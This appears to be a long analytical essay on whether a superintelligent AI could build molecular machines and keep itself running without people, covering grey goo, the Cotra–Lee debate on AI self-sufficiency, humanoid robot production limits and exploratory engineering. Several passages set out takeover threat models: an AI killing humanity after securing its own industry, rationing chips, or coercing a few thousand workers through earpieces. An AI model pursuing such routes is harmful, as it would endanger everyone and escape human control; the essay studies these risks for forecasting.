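The 16% figure now looks far too low. Changing it to 80% and keeping the other factors the same raises the result to 16%. Earlier AI would leave more time before 2040, which should raise the last factor too. Most of the estimate therefore depends on two numbers that don't depend on when AI arrives, and there is little evidence for either.

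Snodin expected a long and visible period of development first, but allowed that AI might speed up the work or that the engineering might be far easier than it looked, perhaps because of surprisingly quick progress with scanning probes. The Ottawa company belongs to Canadian Bank Note, whose project Snodin had listed as one of the two main recipients of well-directed funding, while doubting that its approach was the most promising. The company's recent results are a reason to take the possibility of quick progress with scanning probes a little more seriously, though they are still a long way from a factory.

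### Grey goo

In a 2000 paper, Freitas asked how fast runaway replicators could consume the biosphere. Taking molecules apart and rebuilding them releases heat, which limits how fast replicators can work. He took roughly 4°C of global warming as the threshold for prompt detection. He calculated that replicators slow enough to cause only about that much warming would need around 20 months to consume the biosphere. Faster ones would run hotter and be easier to spot. He concluded that watchful authorities could detect every version he examined early enough to respond.

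An accident of this kind is also easy to avoid. A factory can copy its own parts while bolted to a bench and supplied with special chemicals, so manufacturing doesn't require machines that can find their own materials in the wild. Umbrello and Baum (2018), in *Evaluating Future Nanotechnology*, judge grey goo too unlikely to matter much. They argue that making it deliberately would take great skill and that few people want to destroy all life.

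That last point is about people, so it isn't reassuring about a superintelligence that wanted the Earth's matter for something else and didn't care what happened to life on it. Freitas's heat limit would still apply to such an AI, but his conclusion also depends on someone being able to fight back.

### Whether the technology would do more good than harm

Snodin thought advanced nanotechnology could raise or lower existential risk. It might put weapons of mass destruction within reach of ordinary people, or give governments more destructive weapons. It might also let governments replace nuclear and biological weapons with something more useful to them and less dangerous to everyone else. If it made computers cheaper and faster, transformative AI would come sooner. Snodin couldn't say whether the overall effect would be good or bad, and thought speeding up the technology was probably a mistake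 until that was clearer.

Umbrello and Baum tried to assess the overall effects sector by sector, without quantifying them. They expected benefits for material wealth, the environment and space travel, but were unsure about surveillance. In military affairs, they weighed a large benefit, that cheap precision weapons might persuade governments to give up nuclear ones, against a large danger from terrorists and rogue states. They judged the effect on AI to be harmful, because faster computers would leave people less time to train an AI to behave well as it improved itself.

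They leaned towards thinking molecular manufacturing would be a net benefit, mainly because it might make it cheap to stop and even reverse climate change. They considered this benefit better established than the dangers, but warned that the technology could be a net harm if AI or rogue actors were a bigger risk than they supposed.

Both sides of that comparison have changed since 2018. Solar panels have become far cheaper without molecular machines, so part of the environmental benefit has already arrived. AI has advanced much faster than nanotechnology, which makes it less likely that molecular machines will speed up AI and more likely that AI will develop the machines. In that case, the harm that Umbrello and Baum counted mostly disappears, but their list has no separate entry for an AI that uses the machines for its own purposes.

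## Whether AI could keep itself running without people

An AI that killed everyone would have to keep its own computers running. People operate the power stations, repair the grid and make the chips, so an AI that killed them all today would soon stop working too. Yudkowsky, who expects superintelligence to cause human extinction, has written that a pandemic can't replace independent manufacturing in his argument, because a superintelligence would need its own industry before it made sense to kill the people who keep its computers on.

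### The infrastructure argument

The research group AI Impacts makes the same point against the idea that an AI might kill everyone in a single second, without warning. The chips that run AI systems last about five to seven years. Replacing them requires one of the most complicated supply chains ever created, with only a few key companies at each step and much of the know-how in engineers' heads. A very capable AI might learn to do all this work, but it couldn't be confident of that until it had tried, so killing everyone first would put its own survival at risk.

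The AI could practise keeping itself running beforehand, but AI Impacts expects people to notice. An AI that is making chips or maintaining its own power grid is much easier to detect than one that is lying about its goals. This is reassuring only if people would object, and a company that automated a chip factory to save money would be giving the AI this practice deliberately.

The argument also assumes that the AI wants to survive. AI Impacts thinks an AI without long-term goals would have less reason to kill people, though it concedes that some humans commit murder-suicide.

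A commenter objected that AI Impacts never tries to solve the problem from the AI's side, and so overlooks partial solutions. An AI might, for example, ration its chips. Suppose the world's AI chips would last six years in full use. An AI that ran on 5% of them at a time and kept the rest as spares could make the stock last up to 6/0.05 = 120 years, if unused chips didn't deteriorate. It would still need electricity throughout, and power stations need constant maintenance. But much of today's economy exists to feed, house and entertain people, and an AI could stop running that part.

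The infrastructure argument applies to fewer people than it seems to, because needing human workers gives an AI a reason to spare those workers but no reason to spare anyone else.

### What self-sufficiency requires

*Self-sufficient AI* (Cotra, 2026) turns the problem into a milestone that people can forecast. AI systems are self-sufficient if they could keep making more copies of themselves indefinitely after every human suddenly died. The definition covers software and physical infrastructure, including chips, factories, power stations and the robots that maintain them.

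An AI that knew how to run a power grid would therefore not meet the definition if people still did the physical work. Cotra considers this an advantage, because anyone who disagrees with her forecast is then disagreeing about the future rather than about the meaning of a word. She expects AI companies and chip makers to automate their own operations as soon as they can, and she doubts that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks would delay them by more than a couple of years.

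To survive, the AIs would have to repair and eventually replace everything they ran on. To grow, they could at first make their software more efficient to fit more copies on the same chips. After that, they would need to mine quartz, make it into silicon wafers and then chips, and build data centres and power stations. Over longer periods, they would have to find substitutes for scarce materials, cope with their own pollution and protect themselves from geomagnetic storms.

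In a later essay in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra describes three thresholds on the way to full automation. They compare a sector's output when people and machines work together (*Y*), its output if the people vanished (*M*), and its output if the machines vanished (*P*).

| Threshold | Condition | Meaning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Adequacy | *M* > 0 | Machines can just about manage alone |
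| Parity | *M* > *P* | Losing the machines would hurt more than losing the people |
| Supremacy | *M* > *Y* | Output would rise if the people left |

Farming has not reached even the first threshold, because modern machinery would produce nothing without farmers, although farmers would probably lose well over 90% of their yields without it. Chess programs have reached supremacy, because a human partner only slows them down.

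Adequacy is not quite enough for self-sufficiency. If chips last six years, an AI population has to replace about a sixth of them every year to stay the same size. Automated factories that replaced only a tenth a year would meet the threshold for adequacy, but the population would shrink.

AI supremacy in production, which covers everything from chip factories to power plants, would go far beyond self-sufficiency. Cotra thinks it would require such a wide range of skills that human help would hinder work toward almost any physical goal. Every country would then rely on a fully automated military, and AI systems could easily take over the world if they wanted to. She expects AI to reach supremacy in AI research first, and then to learn physical work from far less data than today's systems need.

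### Two forecasts

*How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a 2026 conversation in Asterisk magazine, contains two very different forecasts. Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within ten years. Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who has written about self-driving cars and delivery robots, gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years. His median forecast is 50 years, and he puts the chance that it never happens at 10% or 20%.

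Cotra also thinks much earlier dates are possible. In her January predictions on Planned Obsolescence, she gave self-sufficient AI a 2.5% chance by the end of 2026. In her main scenario, AI would overtake the best human experts during the year and then work out how to run industry with the humanoid robots and other machines already available. She gave only a 0.5% chance to an AI escaping human control for good in that time, so in most of the cases behind her 2.5%, AI could survive without people but people could still control it.

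Lee's forecast comes largely from watching simple robots spread slowly. Six years before the debate, he visited a university where a company called Starship was delivering lunches with a four-mile-an-hour robot he calls a box on wheels. It seemed to work well, and he wrote that such robots might soon be everywhere. Starship has grown a great deal since, but its robots are still not everywhere. Lee suspects that reliability, maintenance and thin profits held them back, since the hardware needed no major breakthrough.

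He expects humanoid robots to be slower still. He thinks it would take another 10 to 20 years to get from a prototype with all the physical abilities of a person to 100 million or a billion robots that are affordable and easy to repair. This is a large part of his disagreement with Cotra, who allows only a couple of years between capable AI and widespread use in the AI industry.

### Brains, hands and repairs

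Factories already make humanoid robots, but most of the robots aren't very useful. Cotra thinks the main problem is their software, as it was for self-driving cars. If so, better AI could make existing robots useful very quickly.

Lee thinks robots' bodies are also inadequate. Dancing is fairly easy for a robot, but picking something up without crushing it requires exactly the right amount of force. Human hands have many touch sensors and can move very precisely. Clara Collier, who moderated the debate, mentioned the roboticist Rodney Brooks's argument that engineers lack the sensors to record what a skilled hand feels, so they can't collect the data to train a robot. She also gave the usual reply, that robots could use different senses, much as self-driving cars add radar and lasers to their cameras.

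Having a skilled person operate the robot remotely is one way to test which explanation is right. If the person can do the job, the robot's body is good enough and its software is the limitation. Remote operators have handled radioactive material for decades, which supports Cotra's view for some tasks, but doesn't show that they could do delicate repairs as quickly as someone on site.

Lee is also concerned about repairs. A prototype might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on a battery and break down after a few days, whereas a human body can work for decades and heals its own cuts. He says a robot that had to go back to the factory every week with a worn-out elbow motor would not be economically viable.

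But a business needs more reliable robots than an AI needs to keep itself running. Suppose a robot works for 100 hours between breakdowns and each repair takes 20 hours of robot labour. The fleet would spend a fifth of its working time on repairs, which might make it useless to a company that could hire people instead. An AI with no people to hire could tolerate that, provided it could also make the spare parts. Lee concedes that an AI that needed only a thousand robots could get by with ones that broke down every week.

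High repair costs therefore matter mostly because they would stop companies from building large robot fleets. That is still a serious problem for Cotra's forecast, which relies on companies automating for profit. It would be less serious for an AI with enough money or influence to build robots at a loss.

### The last 1% of tasks

Lee expects most factories to choose specialised robots over humanoids. A robot arm bolted to the floor can do 90% of a job if a person sets a box of parts beside it, and it costs less and lasts longer than a robot that can fetch the box. Companies would automate 95% to 99% of the work and hire people for the rest. As they expanded this way, production could grow enormously while still depending on people.

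The remaining tasks would also be scattered around the world. People climb telephone poles, free jammed equipment in mines, and crawl under buildings to connect cables. Lee points out that if an AI needs a mineral from a mine in Chile, someone has to be at that mine to do what the robots can't.

Cotra thinks general-purpose robots would eventually handle these odd jobs, because she expects the automation of physical work to follow a similar pattern to that of mental work. Programmers once automated mental tasks such as arithmetic and chess one at a time. Then companies trained language models on a broad range of text, and the models learned coding, conversation and essay writing at about the same time. The analogy is reasonable, but language models learned from an enormous amount of existing text, and nobody has a comparable record of physical work.

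Cotra guesses that AI systems currently depend on tens of millions of people, and Lee agrees. To see how much automation would change that, suppose the number is 50 million and each person does an equal share of the work.

| Share of the work automated | People still needed |
| --- | --- |
| 99% | 500,000 |
| 99.9% | 50,000 |
| 99.99% | 5,000 |

Lee doubts that the later steps would come quickly because of his experience with self-driving cars. He says Waymo's software already handled 99% of cases correctly ten years ago, but it was very hard to predict how long the company would take to reach 99.99%.

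The number of human workers an AI needs to keep itself running matters even if it never reaches zero. An AI that needed tens of millions would depend on the cooperation of whole societies, which could refuse. Cotra argues that once it needed only thousands, coerced people or willing defectors might be enough to keep it running while it attacked everyone else. The workers wouldn't need much expertise, because the AI could watch through head-mounted cameras and instruct them through earpieces.

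Lee thinks an AI could direct a society in this way a decade or more before robots could replace everyone, if people tolerated it. He expects the scattered jobs to require many more than a few thousand people, but he is unsure whether the minimum would be millions or hundreds of millions. An AI could reduce that number by moving workers between sites or stockpiling materials, though stockpiles would only help temporarily.

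### What chip makers know

Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared and left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because much of what the workers know is tacit knowledge, meaning that nobody has written it down. Thousands of people in Taiwan know things such as which settings a particular machine needs to avoid a particular fault.

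Cotra answers that companies could train AI on this work while the experts were still doing it, because automating it would be profitable. She adds that future AI might learn well enough not to need the experts. It could read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve through trial and error.

The debaters then disagreed about how profitable it would be to automate this work. Lee suspected that chip makers had already automated most routine tasks, and he doubted that replacing the remaining workers would make a factory run much faster. Collier pointed out that a shortage of trained people makes it hard to build new factories in the United States. Cotra added that TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced AI chips, already can't expand fast enough for its customers. Lee suggested that tacit knowledge might be what limits expansion. If so, companies have a strong reason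 to capture that knowledge, which partly supports Cotra's prediction that people will try to automate the work.

The AI might not succeed, however. The trial and error Cotra describes would be slow because making a chip takes three months, and an AI that had already killed the experts would have to relearn the process before its existing chips wore out. If that took 20 years and the chips lasted six, the AI would run out of working chips long before it finished, unless it had rationed them. An AI that had spent years working alongside the experts would be in a much stronger position than Lee's thought experiment implies.

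Chip factories also rely on thousands of suppliers. Collier asked why anyone would bother to automate all the obscure, less profitable parts of the economy that support these factories. Cotra again pointed to general-purpose robots, so her forecast depends heavily on how good those robots become.

### A route without robots

Cotra thinks AI could become self-sufficient without humanoid robots. A superintelligence might first direct people and robots in biology laboratories to develop tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Yudkowsky similarly suggests that an AI could repurpose algae to build enough computing equipment to keep itself running.

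Such machines could avoid most of the obstacles raised in the debate, because they wouldn't need hands, precision gears or a mine in Chile, and they could replace worn-out parts by reproducing. Cotra finds it hard to argue that the chance of this is very low. Lee accepts that a sufficiently smart AI would probably find a way, but thinks it could need a different kind of technology that takes decades to develop. He compares the problem to flight. Engineers have built aircraft far more sophisticated than birds in some ways, but they are nowhere near building a machine with a bird's energy efficiency that can land on a branch.

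Lee's comparison shows that copying biology is difficult, though an AI wouldn't need to copy it exactly. The stronger objection is that an AI would need to run experiments. Algae can already make more algae, but nobody has made an organism that builds computers, and developing one would probably take an AI years of laboratory work. People would do much of that work, or at least supply the laboratories.

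### How many robots factories could make

Denain and Rivière provide the best estimates of how quickly humanoid production could grow from its 2025 level of about 16,000 a year. They imagine that robots suddenly become able to do most manual work, making demand almost unlimited, while ordinary human engineers and managers still run the factories.

Wars are the closest precedents. American fighter plane output grew 1.25-fold a year before the country mobilised for the Second World War and 2.8-fold a year afterwards, a speed-up of about 2.2 times. In the most comparable cases, Denain and Rivière find speed-ups of 1.4 to 2.2 times, which lasted for years while demand stayed high. Starting a new industry was harder. Even with huge government funding, the United States took four years to build synthetic rubber production from almost nothing.

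Building new factories would cause the first delay. A robot factory could take six to nine months to build in China with unlimited funding, and two years or more in most Western countries. Western companies could save time by converting car plants, as Ford did in Louisville in eight to ten months. Making ten million humanoids a year would require about 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas and 40,000 to 120,000 workers.

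The scarcest components are precision gears. Electric motors spin fast but with little turning force, so robots need gears at their joints to trade speed for force. The world makes about 3 million planetary gearboxes a year, and a typical humanoid needs six of them for joints that carry heavy loads, such as the thighs. The limit is therefore

3,000,000 / 6 = 500,000 humanoids a year,

or about 30 times the 2025 output. Another type of gear, common in elbows, gives the same limit, since manufacturers make about 2 million a year and each robot needs four. The real limit is lower because other industries use these gears too. More dexterous hands could lower it further, since Tesla's latest humanoid has about 50 actuators in each hand.

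Gears are much easier to make than computer chips, so manufacturers could increase the supply. If the surge in demand began at the end of 2027, Denain and Rivière think production of 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year would be clearly achievable by the end of 2030. They consider 5 to 10 million plausible if gear makers expanded aggressively, and think more than 15 million would require things to go unusually well.

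If production reached 3 million a year at the end of 2030 and then doubled every year, factories would have made 100 million humanoids by the middle of 2035. That is about seven and a half years after demand took off, somewhat faster than Lee expects but much slower than the couple of years Cotra allows. However, Cotra's forecast may not require 100 million humanoids, because a robot working around the clock would work about four times as many hours as a person with a 40-hour week, and other machines would do much of the work.

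Lee's worry about repairs also applies to the size of the fleet. In the long run, the number of working robots can't exceed yearly production multiplied by how many years a robot lasts. If 3 million robots were built each year, the limit would be 15 million if each lasted five years, but only about 58,000 if each lasted a week without repairs.

Denain and Rivière mostly leave out robots that help build more robots, the process that drives Binder's growth model, and they don't consider what a superintelligent manager could do. Both would speed things up, though politics could slow them down. The Next Web's *Google's new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room* reported in July 2026 that the United States had moved to ban future sales of Chinese-made robots on security grounds. Such a ban would cut American buyers off from the country that can build factories fastest.

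### What AI-controlled robots can do now

Robots are improving quickly. In September 2025 the roboticist Benjie Holson published a set of challenges for humanoids, from opening a door with a round knob to buttoning a shirt and using a key. Holson thought home robots were 15 years away, but according to Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, robots beat the test within months.

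In *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, Parada (2026) announced Google DeepMind's most capable robot model so far, released in November 2026. Gasgoo's *Google Upgrades Robot “Brain,” Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (2026) describes a trial on Mercedes production lines in Hungary and Germany. A humanoid robot picked loose metal brackets out of bins and sorted them into containers with a 96% success rate. One AI model kept track of the overall task while Gemini Robotics 2.5 controlled the arms and hands.

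The trial was a proof of concept, and a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), notes that Google did not disclose how long the task took, how many attempts the robot made or how fast the line was moving. These details greatly affect how much work remains for people. If a robot handled one bracket a minute and failed 4% of the time, someone would have to deal with about 19 mistakes in an eight-hour shift, which is the kind of leftover work that Lee expects humans to keep.

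Results on other tasks were more mixed. 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026), another Chinese report, says the model closed a toolbox lid in 93% of attempts, moved a cup from a hook to a table in 75%, and swept rubbish into a dustpan in 52%. The earlier model it was compared with never completed the toolbox or dustpan task.

*Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie et al., 2026) tested several general-purpose language models as controllers for robots, including a simulated humanoid, a robotic arm and a real four-legged robot. Good results from models not built to control robots would support Cotra's hope that physical skill will come with general ability. How strongly they supported it would depend on how much of the control the model handled itself. The controls ranged from direct motor commands to much more abstract instructions, and a model that can tell a robot to walk to a table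 may not be able to move the robot's legs.

Success in simulation can also be a poor guide to success in a real building. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives a success rate of 89.4% on a simulated test of robot manipulation but only 12% on real household tasks. The tasks differed, so only part of the gap is due to simulation, and the results predate Gemini Robotics 2.5.

None of these tests comes close to measuring self-sufficiency. The robots did short tasks that people had chosen, with equipment that people had set up and would repair if it broke. A more relevant test would be to let machines run a power station or a parts factory for several months with nobody allowed inside, and to record what stopped working and what had to be delivered from outside. The deliveries matter because a factory with no workers could still depend on thousands of people elsewhere.

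### Measurements both would accept

Cotra and Lee agree on much of what to watch over the next two or three years, including how many humanoid robots companies are making and how well the robots work. Cotra would also like to see a graph of improvement in robotic hands, and to know whether engineers could build an excellent hand with $100 million. If they could, the obstacle is cost, which usually falls as production grows. She would forecast a later date for the robot route if general-purpose robots stopped improving.

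Lee puts more weight on price and ease of repair. He would accept a rapid rise in the number of humanoid robots as a sign that he was wrong, even if they were not very good. Cheap, reliable robots with clumsy hands could still do most jobs if people redesigned other machines to have bigger knobs.

Cotra and Lee would disagree if specialised machines took over more and more work while humanoids remained rare. Cotra would count that as progress towards self-sufficiency. Lee would take it as evidence that people still had an essential role, because companies would be automating the work around their human workers without replacing them.

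Counting the people AI still depends on could settle that disagreement. Cotra wants someone to map the whole system that produces and runs AI, record which steps people do and which machines do, and estimate how many people could die without affecting the AIs. Researchers could start with a single company, such as TSMC, and update the estimate every year. Lee's view predicts that the number of people AI depends on would level off while still in the millions, even as robots improved, and Cotra's predicts that it would keep falling.

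## Judging an unbuilt technology from known physics

Drexler's exploratory engineering offers a way to judge machines from known physics before they can be built and tested. Much of what people in the AI debate believe about molecular machines, giant solar collectors and interstellar probes comes from calculations of this kind.

### What a paper design can establish

An exploratory engineer picks a design and calculates how well it would perform, using only well-established science. Phoenix, in *Science vs. engineering vs. theoretical applied nanotechnology*, quotes Drexler's rules for doing this, which exclude any device that would need materials stronger than those that exist or that accepted physical models describe. Szabo (1994), in *Theoretical Applied Science*, similarly excludes wormholes because the physics is too new, and big improvements in long-range weather forecasting because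 they would need a new scientific theory.

The engineer also leaves wide margins. If a calculation shows that a strut could carry 10 tonnes, and the answer might be wrong by a factor of three, the engineer claims only 3 tonnes. The result is a lower bound on what is possible. Better designs may exist, and a flaw in one design doesn't show that the others would fail.

Margins only help with problems the designer has thought of. A strut with a threefold margin will still break if it corrodes and nobody considered corrosion. Hotz's question about barnacles on an ocean data centre concerned this kind of omission.

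Phoenix, who worked for a group that promoted the study of molecular manufacturing, argues that scientists who say the technology can't work should point to a specific error. That is a fair demand of anyone who calls it impossible. Their failure to find an error would be a weaker reason to believe the technology would work, because a long design can contain mistakes that nobody has looked hard enough to find.

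Drexler has said that the method answers "a limited but illuminating range of questions". It gives no date, no cost and no way to build the first machine. *Nanosystems* discusses possible routes, working backwards from a finished factory to things chemists might make sooner. But these routes are much less certain than the performance of the finished product, because each step depends on experiments nobody has done. In 2013 Drexler wrote that revolutionary results "will not come quickly".

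In *My Critique Of Drexler*, on the blog Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson accepts Drexler's physics but finds no argument for the technology arriving suddenly. He guesses that people had come 10% to 30% of the way in the 27 years after *Engines of Creation*. At that pace, the rest would take 63 to 243 years. A commenter replied that the estimate assumes human minds would do all the work, a disagreement that the physics of the finished machine can't settle.

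### Rockets and satellites

The best historical case for the method is the rocket. In 1903 the Russian schoolteacher Konstantin Tsiolkovsky published the equation

change in speed = exhaust speed × ln(starting mass / final mass).

A rocket moves forward by throwing propellant backward, and it has to carry the propellant it will burn later. Each extra bit of speed therefore requires more propellant than the last. Reaching orbit takes about 9.4 km/s, including losses to gravity and air resistance.

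| Propellant | Exhaust speed | Starting mass / final mass | Mass left for everything else |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hydrogen and oxygen | 4.4 km/s | 8.5 | 12% |
| A weak solid fuel | 2 km/s | 110 | 0.9% |

With hydrogen and oxygen, the remaining 12% has to cover the tanks, engines and payload. If tanks and engines took up 10% of the starting mass, less than 2% would be left for the payload. Dropping empty tanks on the way would raise the payload to about 6%, assuming two stages that each supply half the speed, with the same 10% allowance for each stage.

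Futurismic's *Predicting future technologies with Eric Drexler* (2009) quotes Drexler as saying that nobody in the early 20th century had the metalworking techniques or the experience to build large aerospace vehicles. But engineers understood rocket propulsion and could estimate the strength and weight of a large aluminium structure, so those who studied the matter were confident that multistage rockets could reach orbit.

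Epoch AI counts 41 years from Tsiolkovsky's result to the first rocket in space. No one could have predicted that delay from the equation. The rocket that launched the first satellite, in 1957, burned kerosene instead of hydrogen. This didn't affect his result, because he only needed to find one combination that would work.

His argument against solid fuels held up less well. Gunpowder was indeed too weak, but in 1961 NASA put a satellite into orbit with Scout, a rocket whose four stages all burned better solid fuels. A single good design is enough to show that something is possible, but showing that it is impossible requires ruling out every design, including those that use materials nobody has invented yet.

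Arthur C. Clarke's proposal for communication satellites, which Epoch AI puts about 19 years ahead of its time, also began with simple physics. A satellite's distance from the centre of the Earth is

*r* = (*GMP*² / 4π²)^(1/3),

where *G* is the gravitational constant, *M* is the Earth's mass and *P* is the time the satellite takes to go round. If *P* is one day, *r* is about 42,000 km, and a satellite above the equator stays over the same spot. Three of them, evenly spaced, can relay signals to almost everywhere except the polar regions. Clarke imagined stations with crews, and engineers later found that small automatic satellites would do.

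Drexler worked on solar sails, which sunlight pushes through space. McCray's *Exploratory Engineering and Solar Sailing* (2015) describes a test flight, then planned, that would follow decades of design work on these sails.

All these machines needed better versions of things factories already made. Molecular machines need a kind of manufacturing that can so far place only a few carbon atoms at a time, so the gap between design and product is probably wider for them than it was for rockets in 1903.

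### Sound designs that went nowhere

People remember Tsiolkovsky and Clarke because they were right. Other calculations were just as sound, but nobody has put the resulting machines to use.

A nuclear rocket heats hydrogen in a reactor and expels it at about 8 km/s, so it needs a mass ratio of only about 3 to change its speed by 9.4 km/s. The United States ran such engines on the ground in Nevada in the 1960s, and they performed much as engineers expected. The government cancelled the programme in 1973, and half a century later no such rocket had flown. No mission seemed important enough to justify the expense and risk of launching a reactor.

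Space elevators stalled for a different reason. The idea is to hang a cable from a point beyond Clarke's orbit down to the equator, so that vehicles can climb it. The cable must be thickest at the height of that orbit, where it carries the most weight. The ratio of its cross-section there to its cross-section at the ground is

e^(4.8 × 10⁷ × density / strength),

with density in kilograms per cubic metre and strength in pascals. For Kevlar the ratio is more than 200 million. A Kevlar cable one square centimetre across at the ground would need a cross-section of more than 20,000 square metres at its thickest. For carbon nanotubes with a strength of 50 billion pascals, the ratio is about 3.5, which is quite practical. Researchers have measured strengths like that in very small samples, but nobody can make tens of thousands of kilometres of cable that strong.

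The nanotube elevator would satisfy Drexler's rule about materials, because accepted models describe a strong enough material. A design can therefore pass every test of the method and still remain unbuilt indefinitely because nobody knows how to make one part.

A superintelligence with its own factories would still have to learn how to make the cable. It wouldn't need a legislature to pay for a nuclear rocket, though, so human reluctance to build one is weak evidence of what the AI could do.

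### Taking Mercury apart

In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) apply exploratory engineering on a far larger scale. To find out how surprising it is that astronomers see no sign of aliens, they calculate how hard it would be for a civilisation like ours to send self-copying probes to every galaxy it could reach.

Armstrong and Sandberg assume that people will eventually be able to do anything that happens in nature, and that any task someone can perform can be automated. Brains and cells exist, so the first assumption implies that people will eventually be able to build artificial intelligence and self-replicating machines. They expect these within "the next few millennia", which is a much weaker claim than saying AI will soon produce them.

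Each probe carries a replicator that lands, builds copies of itself from local material and sends them on. The only detailed design the paper could draw on weighed 500 tonnes and took 500 years to copy itself. At the other extreme was a theoretical molecular assembler of negligible mass, which, according to the paper, nobody knows how to build. The paper uses a figure of 30 grams, partly because a one-gram acorn can grow into something that makes more acorns. That figure is more a judgement than a calculation, and the comparison is limited because an acorn lands on a planet that already has soil, air and water.

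The launches would need an enormous amount of energy, so Armstrong and Sandberg propose surrounding the Sun with solar collectors made from Mercury. Machines would begin with one square kilometre of solar panels on the planet's surface and use a tenth of the power to throw rock into space. About half the rock would be suitable for collectors, which would take five years to make and put in place. The collectors would then beam power back to Mercury to lift more rock. On these assumptions, the planet would be gone in 31 years, with most of the mass leaving in the last four.

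Nearly all of this speed comes from automation. The first square kilometre of panels could lift about 33 kg of rock a second, a rate at which removing Mercury would take some 300 trillion years. But in five years it would lift enough material for about 670 square kilometres of new collectors. Armstrong and Sandberg point out that the other details hardly matter so long as this loop works. Even if every collector were a tenth as productive, the job would take less than twice as long. If one essential step still needed human workers, however, growth would stop once those workers were fully occupied.

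*Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (Ellery, 2025) calls self-replication a near-term capability for humanity. Ellery also thinks that today's language models are poorly suited to the physical world. Nobody has built a machine that makes a complete copy of itself from raw rock, so the key assumption that such a machine can be built rests, for now, mainly on the example of living things.

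Most of a probe's mass would be the rocket that slows it down on arrival. The last two columns show how long the collectors would take to gather enough energy for all the launches.

| Rocket for slowing down | Launch speed, as a share of light speed | Launch mass with a 30 g replicator | Time with a 30 g replicator | Time with a 500 t replicator |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nuclear fission | 50% | 35 t | 30 minutes | 938 years |
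| Nuclear fusion | 80% | 15 t | 6 hours | 11,400 years |
| Antimatter | 99% | 5 kg | 2.3 hours | 4,390 years |

Armstrong and Sandberg consider their figures for rocket efficiency and for dust between the galaxies the weakest parts of the design. They assume that a fission rocket could reach 90% of the theoretical maximum efficiency, while reactor designs of the time could reach a little over 50%. At 50%, a probe would have to be about 110 times heavier, because the rocket equation is so sensitive to exhaust speed. The launches would then need about two days of collected energy instead of half an hour, which is a huge difference by engineering standards but does not change the conclusion.

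The timetable for disassembling Mercury is less certain. In *Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature*, thequantummilkman finds exploratory engineering fun but easy to criticise, and uses this step as an example. One obvious difficulty is heat. Lifting all of Mercury's mass takes 1.8 × 10³⁰ joules. Armstrong and Sandberg allow another nine times that for processing and losses, and most of that additional energy would end up as heat. They mention that cooling the core might be a problem, but their 31-year estimate doesn't account for it.

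If Mercury's surface had to radiate all that heat in four years, it would reach about 13,000°C, more than twice the temperature of the Sun's surface. Even a hundredth of the heat would make it hot enough to boil iron. If the surface were kept near 700°C, the work would take more than 100,000 years, though engineers could shorten that by processing the rock in orbit or adding huge radiators.

Even 100,000 years is almost nothing in a puzzle about aliens, because the galaxy is billions of years old, but it is a serious problem for anyone who expects AI to take Mercury apart within decades. The calculation is much stronger evidence that the project is possible than that it would take only decades.

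### Limits that bind every design

A few physical laws apply to all designs, including any a superintelligence might think of. They set upper limits on technology, but on Earth most of those limits are far above what current technology achieves.

| Limit | Value | Room left on Earth |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Speed of light | 300,000 km/s | A signal could go halfway round the world in 0.07 seconds |
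| Energy to erase one bit of information | 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature | A leading AI chip of 2022 used over 200 million times as much per operation |
| Waste heat | Depends on how much warming is acceptable | 60 times today's energy use would warm the Earth directly by about 0.6°C |

The speed of light is a major constraint over interstellar distances. Because the universe is expanding, the fastest probes Armstrong and Sandberg considered could reach only about 4 billion of the roughly 170 billion bright galaxies in the observable universe. On Earth, the signal delay is too short to stop one AI from coordinating machines on every continent.

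The comparison for computing is rough, since a single operation on a chip erases many bits. If each operation erased a thousand bits, the chip would still use more than 200,000 times the minimum energy. The limit applies only to erasing information, so computers that avoided erasing it could in principle use less energy.

A fast-growing industry would reach the heat limit first. If energy use doubled every year, it would be 64 times higher after six years. This would directly warm the Earth by about 0.6°C, not counting knock-on effects such as melting ice. A further tenfold increase would bring the direct warming to about 6°C. Solar panels would add less heat than fusion or fission, because much of the sunlight they collect would have warmed the ground anyway.

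This would constrain an industrial explosion if its owners wanted the Earth to stay habitable. It offers much less protection against an AI that didn't care, since many machines can tolerate temperatures that would kill people and crops. An AI would also need far less than 60 times today's energy to overpower humanity. The dangerous technologies under debate fall well within these limits, so physics alone can't show whether anyone could build them.

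### Adding AI to the calculation

Exploratory engineers usually leave open who will do the work. JS Denain and Anson Ho want to change that. In a July 2026 essay for Epoch AI's newsletter, they complain that people have thought hard about how capable AI might become but hardly at all about how difficult particular technologies would be to develop. They propose three steps:

1. Define one technology precisely, such as a probe that can land in another star system, copy itself and launch the copies at a large fraction of the speed of light.
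2. State what the AI is like. An analyst might assume that each AI can replace a remote worker and runs on one advanced chip, then specify how many there are, how fast they think and what actuators they control.
3. Estimate how long these AIs would take to develop the technology, or what resources they would need.

The analyst would then vary the assumptions. Suppose a technology requires 200 rounds of testing in sequence. The tests would take almost 17 years if each round takes a month, but less than four if each takes a week. With an estimate like this, people would at least know whether to argue about the AI's intelligence or about the length of a test.

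Denain and Ho answer three objections. One is that others have already done this work. They reply that people have mostly taken different approaches. Some estimate economic growth, which may be a poor guide to when a particular technology will arrive. Others compare machines with fast-breeding animals, a comparison Denain and Ho consider weak evidence. The only public exception they know of is Binder's solar power system.

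Others object that the future is too uncertain. Denain and Ho answer with the examples of Tsiolkovsky and Clarke, but they admit that they chose these successes to illustrate their point, and that the record might look much worse if the failures were visible too. They add that showing a plausible route to a technology is easier than predicting when it will exist. That is true, but it fits badly with their third step, which requires estimating how long development will take. Tsiolkovsky's success is almost no evidence that anyone can make such an estimate, though it is good evidence that physics can reveal what is possible.

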